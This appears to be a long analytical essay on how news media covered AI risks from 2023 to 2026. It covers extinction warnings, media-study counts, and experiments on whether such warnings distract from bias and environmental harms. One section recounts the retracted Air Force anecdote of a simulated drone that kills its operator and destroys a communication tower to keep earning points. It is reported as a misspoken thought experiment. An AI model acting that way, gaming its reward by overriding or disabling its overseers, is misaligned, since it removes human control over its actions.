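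Time's cover appeared online that same week. Jacobs, who had become Time's editor-in-chief, recalled that the magazine had already gathered "a selection of voices" on the risks of AI by May, which suggests the cover was not a response to the statement. One of the voices was Hendrycks, whose *Survival of the Fittest* (2023) opened a long evolutionary argument with the statement his own centre had just issued.

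Time's cover carried the headline "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I lit up, above the question "How Real is the Risk?" Weiss-Blatt's account of the cover in Freethink leaves out the question. TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring 'End of Humanity' Slammed as Fake News* mentions it but concludes that the magazine's main aim was to grab attention. Time's circulation was then about 1.35 million, and far more people probably saw a picture of the cover than read the accompanying essays.

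A month later Time ran another AI cover story, about an Indian start-up that was trying to pay poor villagers properly for producing the data that AI companies need. Reporting that story meant sending Perrigo to Karnataka, while the extinction issue relied largely on commissioned opinion.

### The drone that killed nobody

Days after the extinction statement, reporters found what seemed to be a real example of AI attacking its operator. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had spoken at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in late May. According to a summary on the society's blog, he described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator told it to spare one, the drone killed the operator. After trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's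 orders.

Vice published the story on 1 June. Its correction notes record what happened next:

| Time | Change to the Vice story |
|---|---|
| 1 June, 8:37 p.m. | Editors put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no actual human had died |
| 2 June, 12:55 a.m. | They changed the headline after the Air Force denied running any such simulation |
| 2 June, 7:30 a.m. | They changed it again after the society reported that Hamilton "misspoke" and had described a thought experiment |

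Vice had asked Hamilton's unit for comment but published before anyone replied. An answer from the Air Force would have stopped the story or changed it. Other outlets also published without confirmation. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* acknowledged that it and others had picked up the remarks from the society's summary, and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* found the claim circulating widely on social media. Checking sources is harder than it looks. dot.LA, a Los Angeles technology site, complained that journalists were failing to vet their sources, but the same article credited the blog post to Hamilton, who had not written it.

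The original mistake was Hamilton's, and the reporters had some reason to trust his account. It was detailed, he was a named officer with a relevant job, and a respectable professional body had published it. But The War Zone, a defence news site, observed that the anecdote sounded like something from the Terminator films, and that might have been a reason to wait for the Air Force to comment.

Vice's article also mentioned a lawyer who had filed invented cases from ChatGPT in a federal court, and a man who had killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. These harms had already happened, but the article presented them as background to an event that had not. The case shows how far a claim could spread when it came from someone with an official title and followed a familiar plot, but one bad week isn't enough to show that reporters checked extinction stories less carefully than stories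 about bias.

### What five journalists told a critic

Weiss-Blatt asked prominent AI journalists why the alarm had been so much more extreme than the earlier backlash against social media. Freethink published parts of the interviews.

Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker attributed the prominence of extinction warnings to fear. People pay more attention to threats than to good news, he said, and AI seems a different kind of threat from social media because it might act by itself and improve very quickly. Social media was "still just people being people". Benj Edwards of Ars Technica said audiences are primed to expect an AI takeover because they grew up with science fiction films about one, and that stories about artificial life go back thousands of years.

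Will Knight of Wired stressed uncertainty. Hassabis had once told him that anyone who claimed to know what AI would do was wrong. That uncertainty helps explain why a warning can stay in the news for so long, since nobody can disprove it and experts on both sides are always available. Karen Hao, then at the Wall Street Journal, said AI produced extreme feelings because its implications were extreme. She also connected future dangers to present ones, saying that people see the harm AI does now and fear what would happen if it got worse.

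Ryan Heath, then at Axios, added a professional motive for preferring critical stories to flattering ones. Accountability is one of the main purposes of news, he argued, and praising a company for its achievements holds nobody to account. Although this is a good reason to be critical, it is a poor reason to cover extinction rather than discrimination, because a police force that jails the wrong man can already be held responsible, while nobody can yet be held responsible for extinction.

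These five people were chosen by Weiss-Blatt, a critic who calls the coverage "mass hysteria" and who published the extracts to preview a book. Weiss-Blatt's larger complaint is that reporters ignored who was funding the warnings. The question put to the five also assumed that the coverage was extreme. They were explaining a mood across the whole industry, in some cases long after the event, not recording why an editor chose one story over another on a particular day. Their answers are useful as possible explanations, and some can be tested.

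### The most-read stories

Three claims about readership are often used to support the fear explanation, and Weiss-Blatt cites all of them. In mid-2023 Steve Rose of the Guardian tweeted that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its companion on best-case scenarios. The investor Ian Hogarth reported that his Financial Times essay, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", was the most-read story on the newspaper's website the day it appeared. Scott, the Microsoft executive, described Roose's column as one of the most-read in the history of the New York Times.

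None of the three comes with published figures. Rose later deleted his tweet, Hogarth was talking about his own essay, and Scott worked for the company whose chatbot the column was about. All three stories were also successes, and writers seldom announce that an article about doom did badly. A story on the front page or at the top of a website also gets more readers partly because an editor put it there, so high readership figures alone don't show that editors were following the audience.

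Rose's fivefold figure is the most useful, because it compares two articles on the same subject in the same newspaper. But it compares bad news with good news. To support the critics' claim, it would have to compare the worst-case article with one on wrongful arrests or water use. The Sydney column is a weak example because people may well have read it for the story of a chatbot in love with a married man.

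### Do negative words get more clicks?

There is much better evidence on bad news in general. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments from Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait. Between January 2013 and April 2015, its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and recorded the clicks. Because the story was the same, if one headline did better, the reason must lie in the presentation.

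One trial tested very different headlines for the same story. A headline that asked people to give up 12 minutes if they supported the troops got clicks from 0.21% of those who saw it. Another, which asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss, got clicks from 0.92%. Few trials showed a difference that large. After discarding unsuitable trials, Robertson and colleagues had 12,448 left, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They counted positive and negative words using standard dictionaries and adjusted for headline length and complexity.

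In a headline of about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These are relative changes, and the average click rate was 1.39%, so if 100,000 people saw a headline, one more negative word would bring about 32 extra clicks on top of 1,390. The effect is small, but a publisher with hundreds of stories a week might find it worthwhile.

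The researchers then looked at particular emotions, expecting fear, anger and sadness all to attract readers. The table shows how much the odds of a click change when the share of each type of word rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much headlines typically differ.

| Type of word | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Negative | +1.5% |
| Positive | −0.8% |
| Sadness | +0.7% |
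| Joy | −0.9% |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Anger | No clear effect |

Fear words made people slightly less likely to click, which counts against the idea that extinction stories spread because fear sells. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for clicking, which is private. Other research on sharing gives that some support. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports the finding stated in its title, and *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study of the New York Times in which readers were more likely to share articles that expressed strong emotions. But that study also found an advantage for positive articles.

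In a further, unplanned analysis, Robertson and colleagues found that headlines expressing outrage or disapproval got more clicks. A story about a hiring tool that marks women down seems more likely to provoke outrage than a philosophical argument about superintelligence. But moral language reduced clicks, and a discrimination story is hard to write without it. The experiments therefore don't show a clear advantage for either subject.

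They have other limits too. Upworthy presented itself as a positive site, its visitors were not typical newspaper readers, and the trials ended more than seven years before ChatGPT. Counting words from a dictionary can miss a frightening sentence made of ordinary words. Above all, because the trials held the story constant, they cannot show which of two different stories people would rather read.

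Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, ran a laboratory study in 17 countries on six continents to test whether the preference for bad news extends beyond English-speaking countries. Warren (2019), in *People's responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market*, writes that the 1,156 participants each watched seven BBC reports, two of them about their own country. Sensors recorded their heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. The cheerful clips included gorillas returning to the wild and New Zealanders teaching dogs to drive, and one of the grim ones was about a United Nations war crimes investigation.

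On average, people reacted more strongly to the negative reports. But many participants showed no difference or the opposite reaction, and the bias was not statistically significant in every country, according to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*. The researchers concluded that newsrooms might be underestimating the audience for good news. Participants watched the reports they were given, so the study measures arousal rather than choice.

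### Why bad news isn't enough

Both studies support, with qualifications, the newsroom saying "if it bleeds, it leads". But wrongful arrests and drained reservoirs are bad news too, so negativity alone can't explain why extinction warnings would reach the front page ahead of them.

If negativity decided what editors published, it is also hard to see why so much AI news was positive. Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), a reprint of an article by Rasmus Nielsen, cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which reported largely positive coverage.

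Newsrooms do not usually rank stories by how many people might die, so the scale of the threat does not by itself explain why extinction warnings reached the front page, although defenders of the fear explanation could fairly point out that extinction is the worst news possible and that no other AI story threatens every reader. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does try to cover existential dangers first, and in 2020 its editor put its coverage at about 40% nuclear weapons and 40% climate change. Columbia Journalism Review called that approach rare. If scale alone were enough, nuclear war would have been on the front page throughout the spring of 2023. Early that year, the Bulletin had just moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of danger, closer to midnight than ever before, largely because of the war in Ukraine.

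### Novelty, famous sources and a simple message

The idea that AI could cause human extinction was not new. Stephen Hawking had raised it with the BBC in 2014, two years before ProPublica's investigation made algorithmic bias a prominent news subject. But by 2023, readers could try a powerful system for themselves, and people who had built such systems were frightened of them. Few people had ever held a conversation with a machine that could do what ChatGPT did, and The Ringer (2023) introduced a podcast interview with Roose by comparing AI to "the discovery of an alien intelligence".

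Science fiction may be part of the explanation. Galtung and Ruge thought that the most newsworthy events are surprising but still fit what people expect. A machine turning on its makers would do both, because the event would be astonishing but the plot is familiar. Roose wrote that his conversation with Sydney had reached the point where, in a film, an engineer would pull the plug. According to dot.LA, Fox News compared research on self-healing artificial skin to the Terminator. Bias has no equally famous equivalent in popular culture. If Roose was right that training on science fiction shaped the chatbot's replies, Sydney was reproducing a plot from old novels, and its replies were news partly because journalists and readers recognised that plot.

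If novelty matters, its effect should fade. Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks as the site aged, which Robertson and colleagues take as a sign that readers got used to them. Similarly, Weiss-Blatt wrote in Freethink that the mood of AI news had moved from threat towards opportunity over the previous year, though politics and the stock market could also explain that change. Novelty also favours stories other than extinction warnings. Companies constantly supply new models and features to write about, as the journalism professor Marisa Porto told Straight Arrow for *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. Much of the reporting on bias follows up on whether a product worked and what damage it did, which is the kind of reporting Porto thinks is missing.

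The effect of famous sources on coverage is easier to test, because two prominent researchers left Google. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on bias, energy use and other problems with language models. Hinton left in May 2023 and warned about more powerful AI. The New York Times and many other outlets covered both departures, so a prominent researcher's break with Google could put existing harms in the news too. But Hinton was better known, he spoke when ChatGPT had made AI a daily subject, and his warning concerned everybody, so comparing the two cases cannot establish which difference mattered most.

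Extinction coverage in 2023 seems to have relied heavily on the industry. An essay in Flux complained that reports on the existential danger did not mention Joy Buolamwini, whose audit had exposed errors in face analysis, and barely cited Gebru, although both had warned about AI for years. The essay gives examples but no count. The extinction statement is better evidence that status mattered. Yudkowsky had made the same basic claim for about two decades, mostly to a specialist audience. When the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement, it made international news the same day.

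A warning didn't need a famous source to get coverage, though. Time published Yudkowsky's essay two months before the statement, and Colonel Hamilton's rank and job title were enough to get him attention even though hardly anyone outside the Air Force had heard of him.

The extinction statement was also very simple, much simpler than the mathematics behind the COMPAS dispute, but an editor can make almost anything simple. The pause letter contained a range of proposals, and most people heard that Musk wanted to stop AI for six months. Stories about bias can be just as short: the software picked the wrong man, and the police arrested him. But those stories take more work to prove. Reporters didn't have to prove the extinction claim, because the people making it were also the news.

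Cost and famous sources together fit the events of 2023 better than fear does, and novelty helps to explain the timing. Researchers could separate these causes by showing editors pairs of pitches that differ in only one respect, such as the fame of the source or the danger described, and asking which they would put on the front page. Robertson and colleagues had similarly controlled comparisons of headlines, but their data measured readers' responses to stories that editors had already chosen.

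## What counts of news articles found, 2022 to 2026

The warnings that reached the front page in 2023 were a small part of what newspapers published about AI. The largest count of that wider coverage, by Allaham and colleagues, covers January 2022 to October 2024. Among articles that mentioned some harm or risk from AI, 13.0% mentioned discrimination, 7.24% existential risk and 1.86% environmental costs. By volume, extinction overshadowed environmental costs but not bias. The gap between bias and extinction is less certain than the percentages make it look, because a language model did most of the sorting.

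### From 1.2 million links to 16,312 articles

The team searched GDELT, a database that monitors online news around the world, for 41 terms connected with AI. Some, such as "ChatGPT" and "machine learning", were obvious choices, but others, such as "virtual reality" and "weapons system", would also match stories that had very little to do with AI. The search returned links from 21,383 outlets in 30 countries, and most of the work after that was removing articles.

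| What remained after each step | Articles |
|---|---|
| Links returned by the search | 1,218,058 |
| Published by an outlet on a list of national news sites | 235,636 |
| Published by an outlet with a usable political rating | 163,314 |
| Text successfully downloaded | 42,853 |
| Describes some effect of AI, good or bad | 32,439 |
| Describes at least one negative effect | 16,312 |

Restricting the articles to a list of national news sites removed company and technical blogs. The political ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, and the team dropped outlets the site classed as satire, conspiracy, questionable or "pro-science". The largest proportional loss after the first filter came at the download stage, because nearly three quarters of the remaining articles were behind paywalls or sign-up pages, or had disappeared.

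GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, did the last two steps. It judged whether each article described an effect of AI on people or society, then wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect. This produced 47,731 summaries from articles in 27 countries. Only 38% of the downloaded articles described a negative effect, which fits the older British finding that much AI news is about products and company announcements.

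### Bias, extinction and the environment compared

Two of the researchers read 1,060 of the statements and sorted them by type of harm. GPT-4o then labelled the whole collection. An article counted towards every category that at least one of its statements fell into, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Type of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | 8,250 |
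| – economic, including job losses | 25.3% | 4,130 |
| – deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 3,020 |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | 5,370 |
| – privacy | 13.6% | 2,220 |
| – discrimination | 13.0% | 2,120 |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% | 2,320 |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.29% | 1,350 |
| Existential | 7.24% | 1,180 |
| Environmental | 1.86% | 300 |

Jobs, deepfakes and privacy all received more coverage than extinction. Allaham and colleagues concluded that the press was more concerned with harms people could already see than with warnings about superintelligence. They called the near-absence of environmental coverage "perplexing", given how heated climate politics had become.

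The percentages include any article that mentions a harm, even if its main subject is something else. An article about chatbots in schools that quotes one sentence about human extinction counts as much as a cover story on the subject. Fewer than 7.24% of the articles were therefore mainly about extinction, and fewer than 13.0% were mainly about bias. The percentages also exclude AI articles that mentioned no harm. Of the 42,853 articles downloaded, about one in 36 mentioned existential risk, one in 20 discrimination and one in 140 environmental costs.

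Existential risk appeared in 56% as many articles as discrimination (7.24 ÷ 13.0) and 3.9 times as many as environmental costs (7.24 ÷ 1.86). These ratios compare only the number of articles. Total attention is roughly that number multiplied by the articles' average prominence or readership. If the 2,120 articles mentioning discrimination had averaged 10,000 reads each, they would have had 21.2 million in total. To match that, the 1,180 articles mentioning existential risk would have needed about 18,000 reads each, and the 300 mentioning environmental costs about 70,000 each.

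A multiple of 1.8 is not implausible for extinction, which was the subject of a bleak headline on the cover of Time. But it would have to hold for the average article, including business stories that mention extinction near the end, and the study recorded neither placement nor readership. Critics who say that extinction overshadowed bias could still be right about prominence or reach, but they would need evidence other than article counts. The counts already support their claim about environmental costs, which appeared in far fewer articles than extinction did.

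### How well GPT-4o sorted the statements

The researchers tested GPT-4o against the 1,060 statements they had sorted by hand. The model did much worse than the two people, whose agreement with each other scored 0.97 on a standard measure with a maximum of 1.

Two kinds of error matter here. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The researchers had identified 38 statements about existential risk. GPT-4o found 36 of them, a recall of 0.95, but it used the label about 48 times, which gives a precision of 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

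F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.95 ÷ (0.75 + 0.95) = 0.84

The study's macro F1 was only 0.60, where 1 is a perfect score. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, with small categories counting as much as large ones.

| Category | Statements sorted by hand | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
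| Existential | 38 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Legal and rights-related | 170 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| No negative effect | 97 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average of all 13 categories | | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The average is low partly because GPT-4o correctly labelled only about five of the 97 statements that described no harm. It assigned the rest to some type of harm, so it probably overstated the amount of harm in the coverage generally. It did much better than its average on existential and environmental statements, although 18 environmental cases are too few to prove that it never makes mistakes on them. The team published a score for the wider legal group but not for discrimination alone.

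The instructions printed in the paper give the wrong definition for "existential_threats". It is about unequal access to AI and matches the definition for a different category, ethical impact. The correct definition appears elsewhere in the appendix. If GPT-4o received the instructions as printed, it presumably relied on the category's name, since it still found 36 of the 38 cases. The error could explain some of the dozen or so statements that it wrongly labelled existential.

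If GPT-4o overused the existential risk label at the same rate throughout, the true share of articles mentioning existential risk would be closer to 5.7% than 7.24%. The average article mentioning it would then need to be about 2.3 times as prominent as the average article mentioning discrimination for the two topics to have equal prominence overall.

The hand-sorted statements are a reason to adjust the other way. The researchers put 38 of them under existential risk and 37 under discrimination, nearly a tie. But a single article about extinction may contain several such statements. GPT-4o assigned 1,647 statements to existential risk across about 1,180 articles, or 1.4 per article. If articles mentioning discrimination usually contained only one statement about it, discrimination would lead by only about 1.3 to 1 in statements, and a random sample with fewer than 40 of each could easily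 show a tie. If those articles also averaged 1.4, a tie would be rather surprising.

The lead for discrimination could therefore be anything from very small to a little over double. Even a tie would contradict the claim that extinction warnings crowded bias out of the news by outnumbering it. Existential risk's lead over environmental costs is more certain, at about two to one in the hand-sorted statements and almost four to one in the articles.

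### What the sample leaves out

Allaham and colleagues collected only articles in English. Of the articles they downloaded, 43% came from the United States and none came from Latin America. African and Asian countries are represented only by their English-language press, which may have different interests from newspapers in other local languages.

Paywalls could distort the result in either direction, because subscription newspapers publish many of the expensive investigations into biased software but also prominent essays about superintelligence. Paywalls did not exclude these newspapers altogether. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a six-country study by the same team using similar methods, lists the New York Times, the Washington Post and the London Times among its sources. Its largest source was Forbes, with 836 articles, ahead of the Guardian with 803 and Fortune with 593.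 A sample with so much business journalism is likely to contain many articles about jobs and investment.

Timing is a more serious gap. The published figures combine 34 months, so they cannot show whether extinction briefly overtook bias in May and June 2023. A subject can lead the news for three weeks, long enough for people to remember it as dominant, and still make up a small share of three years' coverage. The collection also ended in October 2024, before the data-centre disputes of 2025 and 2026, so the 1.86% for environmental costs is probably the figure most in need of an update.

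### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Existential risk was more common in right-leaning outlets, although much of the complaint about extinction coverage comes from the political left. It appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about AI's negative effects, compared with 6.8% in left-leaning outlets. Environmental costs appeared in 0.7% of such articles on the right and 2.4% on the left. Right-leaning outlets therefore ran about 13 articles mentioning existential risk for every one mentioning environmental costs, while left-leaning outlets ran fewer than three.

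Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated least biased mentioned almost every kind of harm less often than outlets at either end of the political spectrum. The figure for existential risk was highest, at 23.1%, in right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but the sample contained very few articles from them. Among regions as a whole, Europe and the Middle East had the highest share at 9.0%, compared with 6.7% in North America.

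The counts can include articles that mention a risk only to dismiss it, which may affect the right-leaning figure in particular. The six-country study includes 116 articles from the conservative site NewsBusters, which attacked "AI Doomerism" in 2026. GPT-4o's instructions were to summarise every negative effect in an article, with no exception for those the writer was mocking, so an attack on extinction warnings could easily have been counted as a warning.

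### How the six-country study hides the environment

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* covers the same 34 months in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It found 12,385 articles describing negative effects of AI. On a test of 300 statements, GPT-4o scored a macro F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study.

This study's higher score comes with broader categories, so the score alone doesn't make it the better study for settling the argument. It uses the seven groups of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. One group, "socioeconomic and environmental harms", combines environmental damage with five other subjects: concentrated power, inequality and worse jobs, the devaluing of human work, competition between AI developers, and failures of regulation. If GPT-4o mistook a statement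 about electricity use for one about unemployment, the error would lower its score in the 27-country study but not in this one.

The combined category appeared in 37.4% of the American articles and 44.7% of the South African ones. If environmental costs appeared in 1.86% of the articles here too, they would appear in only about one in 20 of the American articles in that category. Someone who saw only the label could still conclude that the press was giving environmental harm a great deal of attention.

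Extinction is similarly hard to find, because it falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with chatbots that make mistakes, systems nobody can explain and the welfare of AI systems. Bias shares the discrimination category with hate speech and other toxic content. In the American sample, the safety category appeared in 1,604 articles and the discrimination category in 1,616. These similar totals don't show that extinction and bias received equal coverage, because an article about an unreliable medical chatbot would have counted towards the first and one about an abusive chatbot towards the second.

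Another problem with the "discrimination" category is that it combines different kinds of complaint. It appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning articles included complaints that Google's Gemini had portrayed the American founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against non-white applicants, and on Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her for carjacking because of a facial-recognition match. Critics who say that newspapers neglect algorithmic bias mean stories like Woodruff's. If the 13.0% in the 27-country study also includes complaints about "woke" chatbots, it overstates the coverage those critics want.

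The two studies aren't independent checks on each other either, because the same three researchers took articles from the same database for the same months and used the same model to sort them.

### Why some studies found alarm

Other researchers, most of whom studied headlines, found AI news much more negative. *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) analysed 67,091 headlines that Google News listed between November 2020 and February 2024. It concluded that they contained "an unreasonable level of emotional negativity" and fear-inducing language.

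This is about 24,000 more items than Allaham and colleagues had after downloading, but the two collections also differ in kind. Google News lists press releases, trade publications and company blogs alongside newspapers, and one of the largest sources was PR Newswire, which distributes companies' announcements. The definition of "unreasonable" matters more, because the paper starts from the view that AI is no more dangerous than a mathematics textbook, and anyone who accepts that will find most warnings excessive. The paper also compares frightening headlines to a pinch of cyanide in a large bowl of rice, which is enough to do harm. On that view, a low share of extinction stories would not be reassuring. This is a fair point about influence, but finding out whether a few headlines have such an effect would require studying readers as well as counting headlines.

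Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, looked for "AI anxiety", their term for unease conveyed by news that presents AI as a kind of alien, independent of the people who build it. They collected 1,682 headlines published between June 2022 and May 2023 in ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States.

The number of headlines rose from 273 in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 1,409 in the six months after. The anxiety index rose by 10.59% overall, with a 61.41% increase in the regional newspapers and a 6.82% decrease in the national ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms new to the subject were less prepared to cover it calmly. The Münchner Merkur, for example, published almost 38 times as many AI headlines after the launch as before. Spain's La Voz de Galicia had been covering AI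 for longer, often through local people and projects, and had the lowest anxiety score of the ten newspapers.

The index would be a poor measure of extinction coverage. It combines nine features of a headline, such as whether AI is the grammatical subject, whether the verb is one normally used for people, and how many questions and pronouns the headline contains. A headline that mentions no danger, such as "Will ChatGPT write your wedding speech?", could score quite highly. Only one feature concerns dangers, and it covers losing control of AI, losing jobs to it, and its use to "discriminate, kill, disinform, steal", so a headline about a racist algorithm could raise the anxiety score just as one about extinction would.

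The dates also don't fit well with the idea that extinction warnings drove the anxiety. The index started to fall in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, and the sample ends on 31 May, the day after the extinction statement. Even when the headlines were most anxious, more of them were positive than negative.

British headlines about ChatGPT seem to have been similarly mixed. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite a 2023 study by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins, who found "sensationalized" coverage but thought it more nuanced than a split between positive and negative. According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Roe and Perkins found no strong political polarisation in the headlines. The 2018 British study found a clearer divide between left and right, but headlines may be too short to show such a divide.

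Headlines are useful for studying how AI news feels to someone scrolling past it. They are much less useful for finding out which harms newspapers cover, because an article may mention bias or water use only near the end. Editors also write headlines to attract attention, so a study of headlines will tend to find more drama than a study of whole articles.

### Dutch news and its readers

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) compared Dutch news with its readers' opinions to find out whether ChatGPT had set off a moral panic, meaning a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. They expected coverage to increase and become more negative, and readers' opinions to follow.

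Researchers collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that 11 Dutch news organisations published between January and October 2023. Software translated every sentence containing "ChatGPT" into English and rated it positive, neutral or negative. Over the same months, a survey company repeatedly questioned a panel of Dutch adults. The first round produced 1,212 usable responses and the last produced 750. The researchers estimated each person's exposure to the coverage from the newspapers and news sites they said they used and what those outlets had published in the previous four weeks.

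Coverage rose and then declined. Its overall tone did not change, although the share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones grew. The researchers estimated that people with high exposure had a 54% chance of learning that ChatGPT existed between one survey and the next, compared with 45% for people with low exposure. But exposure made no detectable difference to how large an effect they expected ChatGPT to have on society, or whether they thought it would be good or bad. Over time, the panel came to expect a slightly smaller and slightly better effect.

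The period included the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement, so the lack of a panic is informative. It does not show that Dutch newspapers ignored those warnings, because the software would rate an article neutral if it reported Hinton's fears about future machines at length but mentioned ChatGPT only in a neutral sentence. The exposure figures are estimates, since people who subscribed to a newspaper may not have read its article about AI. But they are a better test of influence than counting frightening headlines and assuming readers believed them.

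### Why others found caution or optimism

Vicsek and colleagues found no panic and little excitement in the three American newspapers they studied. Of the 208 articles, 46% presented AI's benefits as outweighing its costs, and 37% presented the reverse. The most common complaint was that AI did not work very well, which 53% of the articles raised in some form. Only five articles mentioned mass unemployment.

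The tone varied by newspaper. Half of the Washington Post's articles focused mainly on AI's drawbacks, compared with only 27% of the Wall Street Journal's. The tone varied even more with the sources quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The sources may not explain the whole difference, because journalists may also write differently about different products. Even so, the press will look optimistic in a sample full of product launches and worried in one full of political hearings.

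The studies measured different things, which helps to reconcile their findings. Dubèl and colleagues measured the tone of sentences about one product, and Sanguinetti and Palomo measured the style of headlines. Allaham and colleagues counted harms regardless of tone, after discarding every article that mentioned none. The same newspaper could write positively about most AI products, use unsettling headlines, and mention discrimination more often than extinction.

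Environmental harm got little coverage by any measure researchers used. In the American newspapers, 8% of articles mentioned an environmental benefit of AI, such as saving energy, but no category for environmental harm was among the drawbacks that reached 5%.

Vicsek and colleagues published their study in 2026, but the articles they studied predate ChatGPT. The most recent article in any of these samples is from October 2024, so the best available count was almost two years out of date when critics complained in September 2026 that extinction had taken over the news.

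## The dispute over distraction, industry interest and funding, 2023 to 2026

A newer count still wouldn't test the distraction claim. Even if newspapers published more articles about bias than about extinction, they could have published more about bias without the extinction warnings. Nobody can directly observe how many they would have published, which may be why the argument has lasted so long. It began well before the headlines of 2023. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which draws on interviews from before ChatGPT, an arts and humanities scholar said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

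### Four versions of the claim

Critics who call extinction warnings a distraction may mean that the warnings take news coverage, public concern, lawmakers' time or research money away from existing harms, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| What the warnings might take | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Space in the news | Monthly counts from the same newsrooms in which stories on existing harms fall as extinction stories rise, ideally with records of rejected pitches |
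| Public concern | Experiments in which people read extinction stories and then rate other harms |
| Lawmakers' time | Bills, hearings and summit agendas from before and after the warnings |
| Research money | Grant records showing that funders moved money out of work on existing harms |

One version of the distraction claim can be true while another is false. For example, a government might hold a summit about extinction while voters go on worrying about their jobs. And although news space is limited, an extinction story could displace a report on a new phone rather than an investigation of a hiring tool.

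No published study seems to have tested the first version with monthly counts. There is much better evidence on public concern.

### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Of the participants, 9,300 were in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risk, another about immediate harms, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

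Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

In the third and largest experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. Bias, misinformation and job losses were among their main worries, even after they had read about extinction. They expected both kinds of harm to have roughly the same impact, perhaps because many took existential harm to mean something milder than human extinction.

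The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12* |
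| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk, and mostly either had no effect on their other worries or slightly increased them. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (adjusted P = 0.051). Study 3 did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the Study 3 result, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely. But half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so there is still a small possibility that the fall was real among British participants.

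In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes cautiously said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiments support little more than that. Participants read a few headlines in one sitting and answered immediately, whereas critics are worried about years of coverage. Asking participants about the immediate harms also reminded them of those harms. Someone who rates biased software as a serious problem when asked may never think of it otherwise, and agenda-setting is largely about what people think of without a reminder. Energy and water were not among the leading concerns that Hoes and Gilardi named, so the results provide little evidence about environmental costs.

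Above all, the researchers chose the headlines, so the study could not show whether extinction coverage leads editors to run fewer stories on other harms. A newspaper's readers could care just as much about wrongful arrests after a month of extinction coverage, even if its editor had turned down two stories about those arrests.

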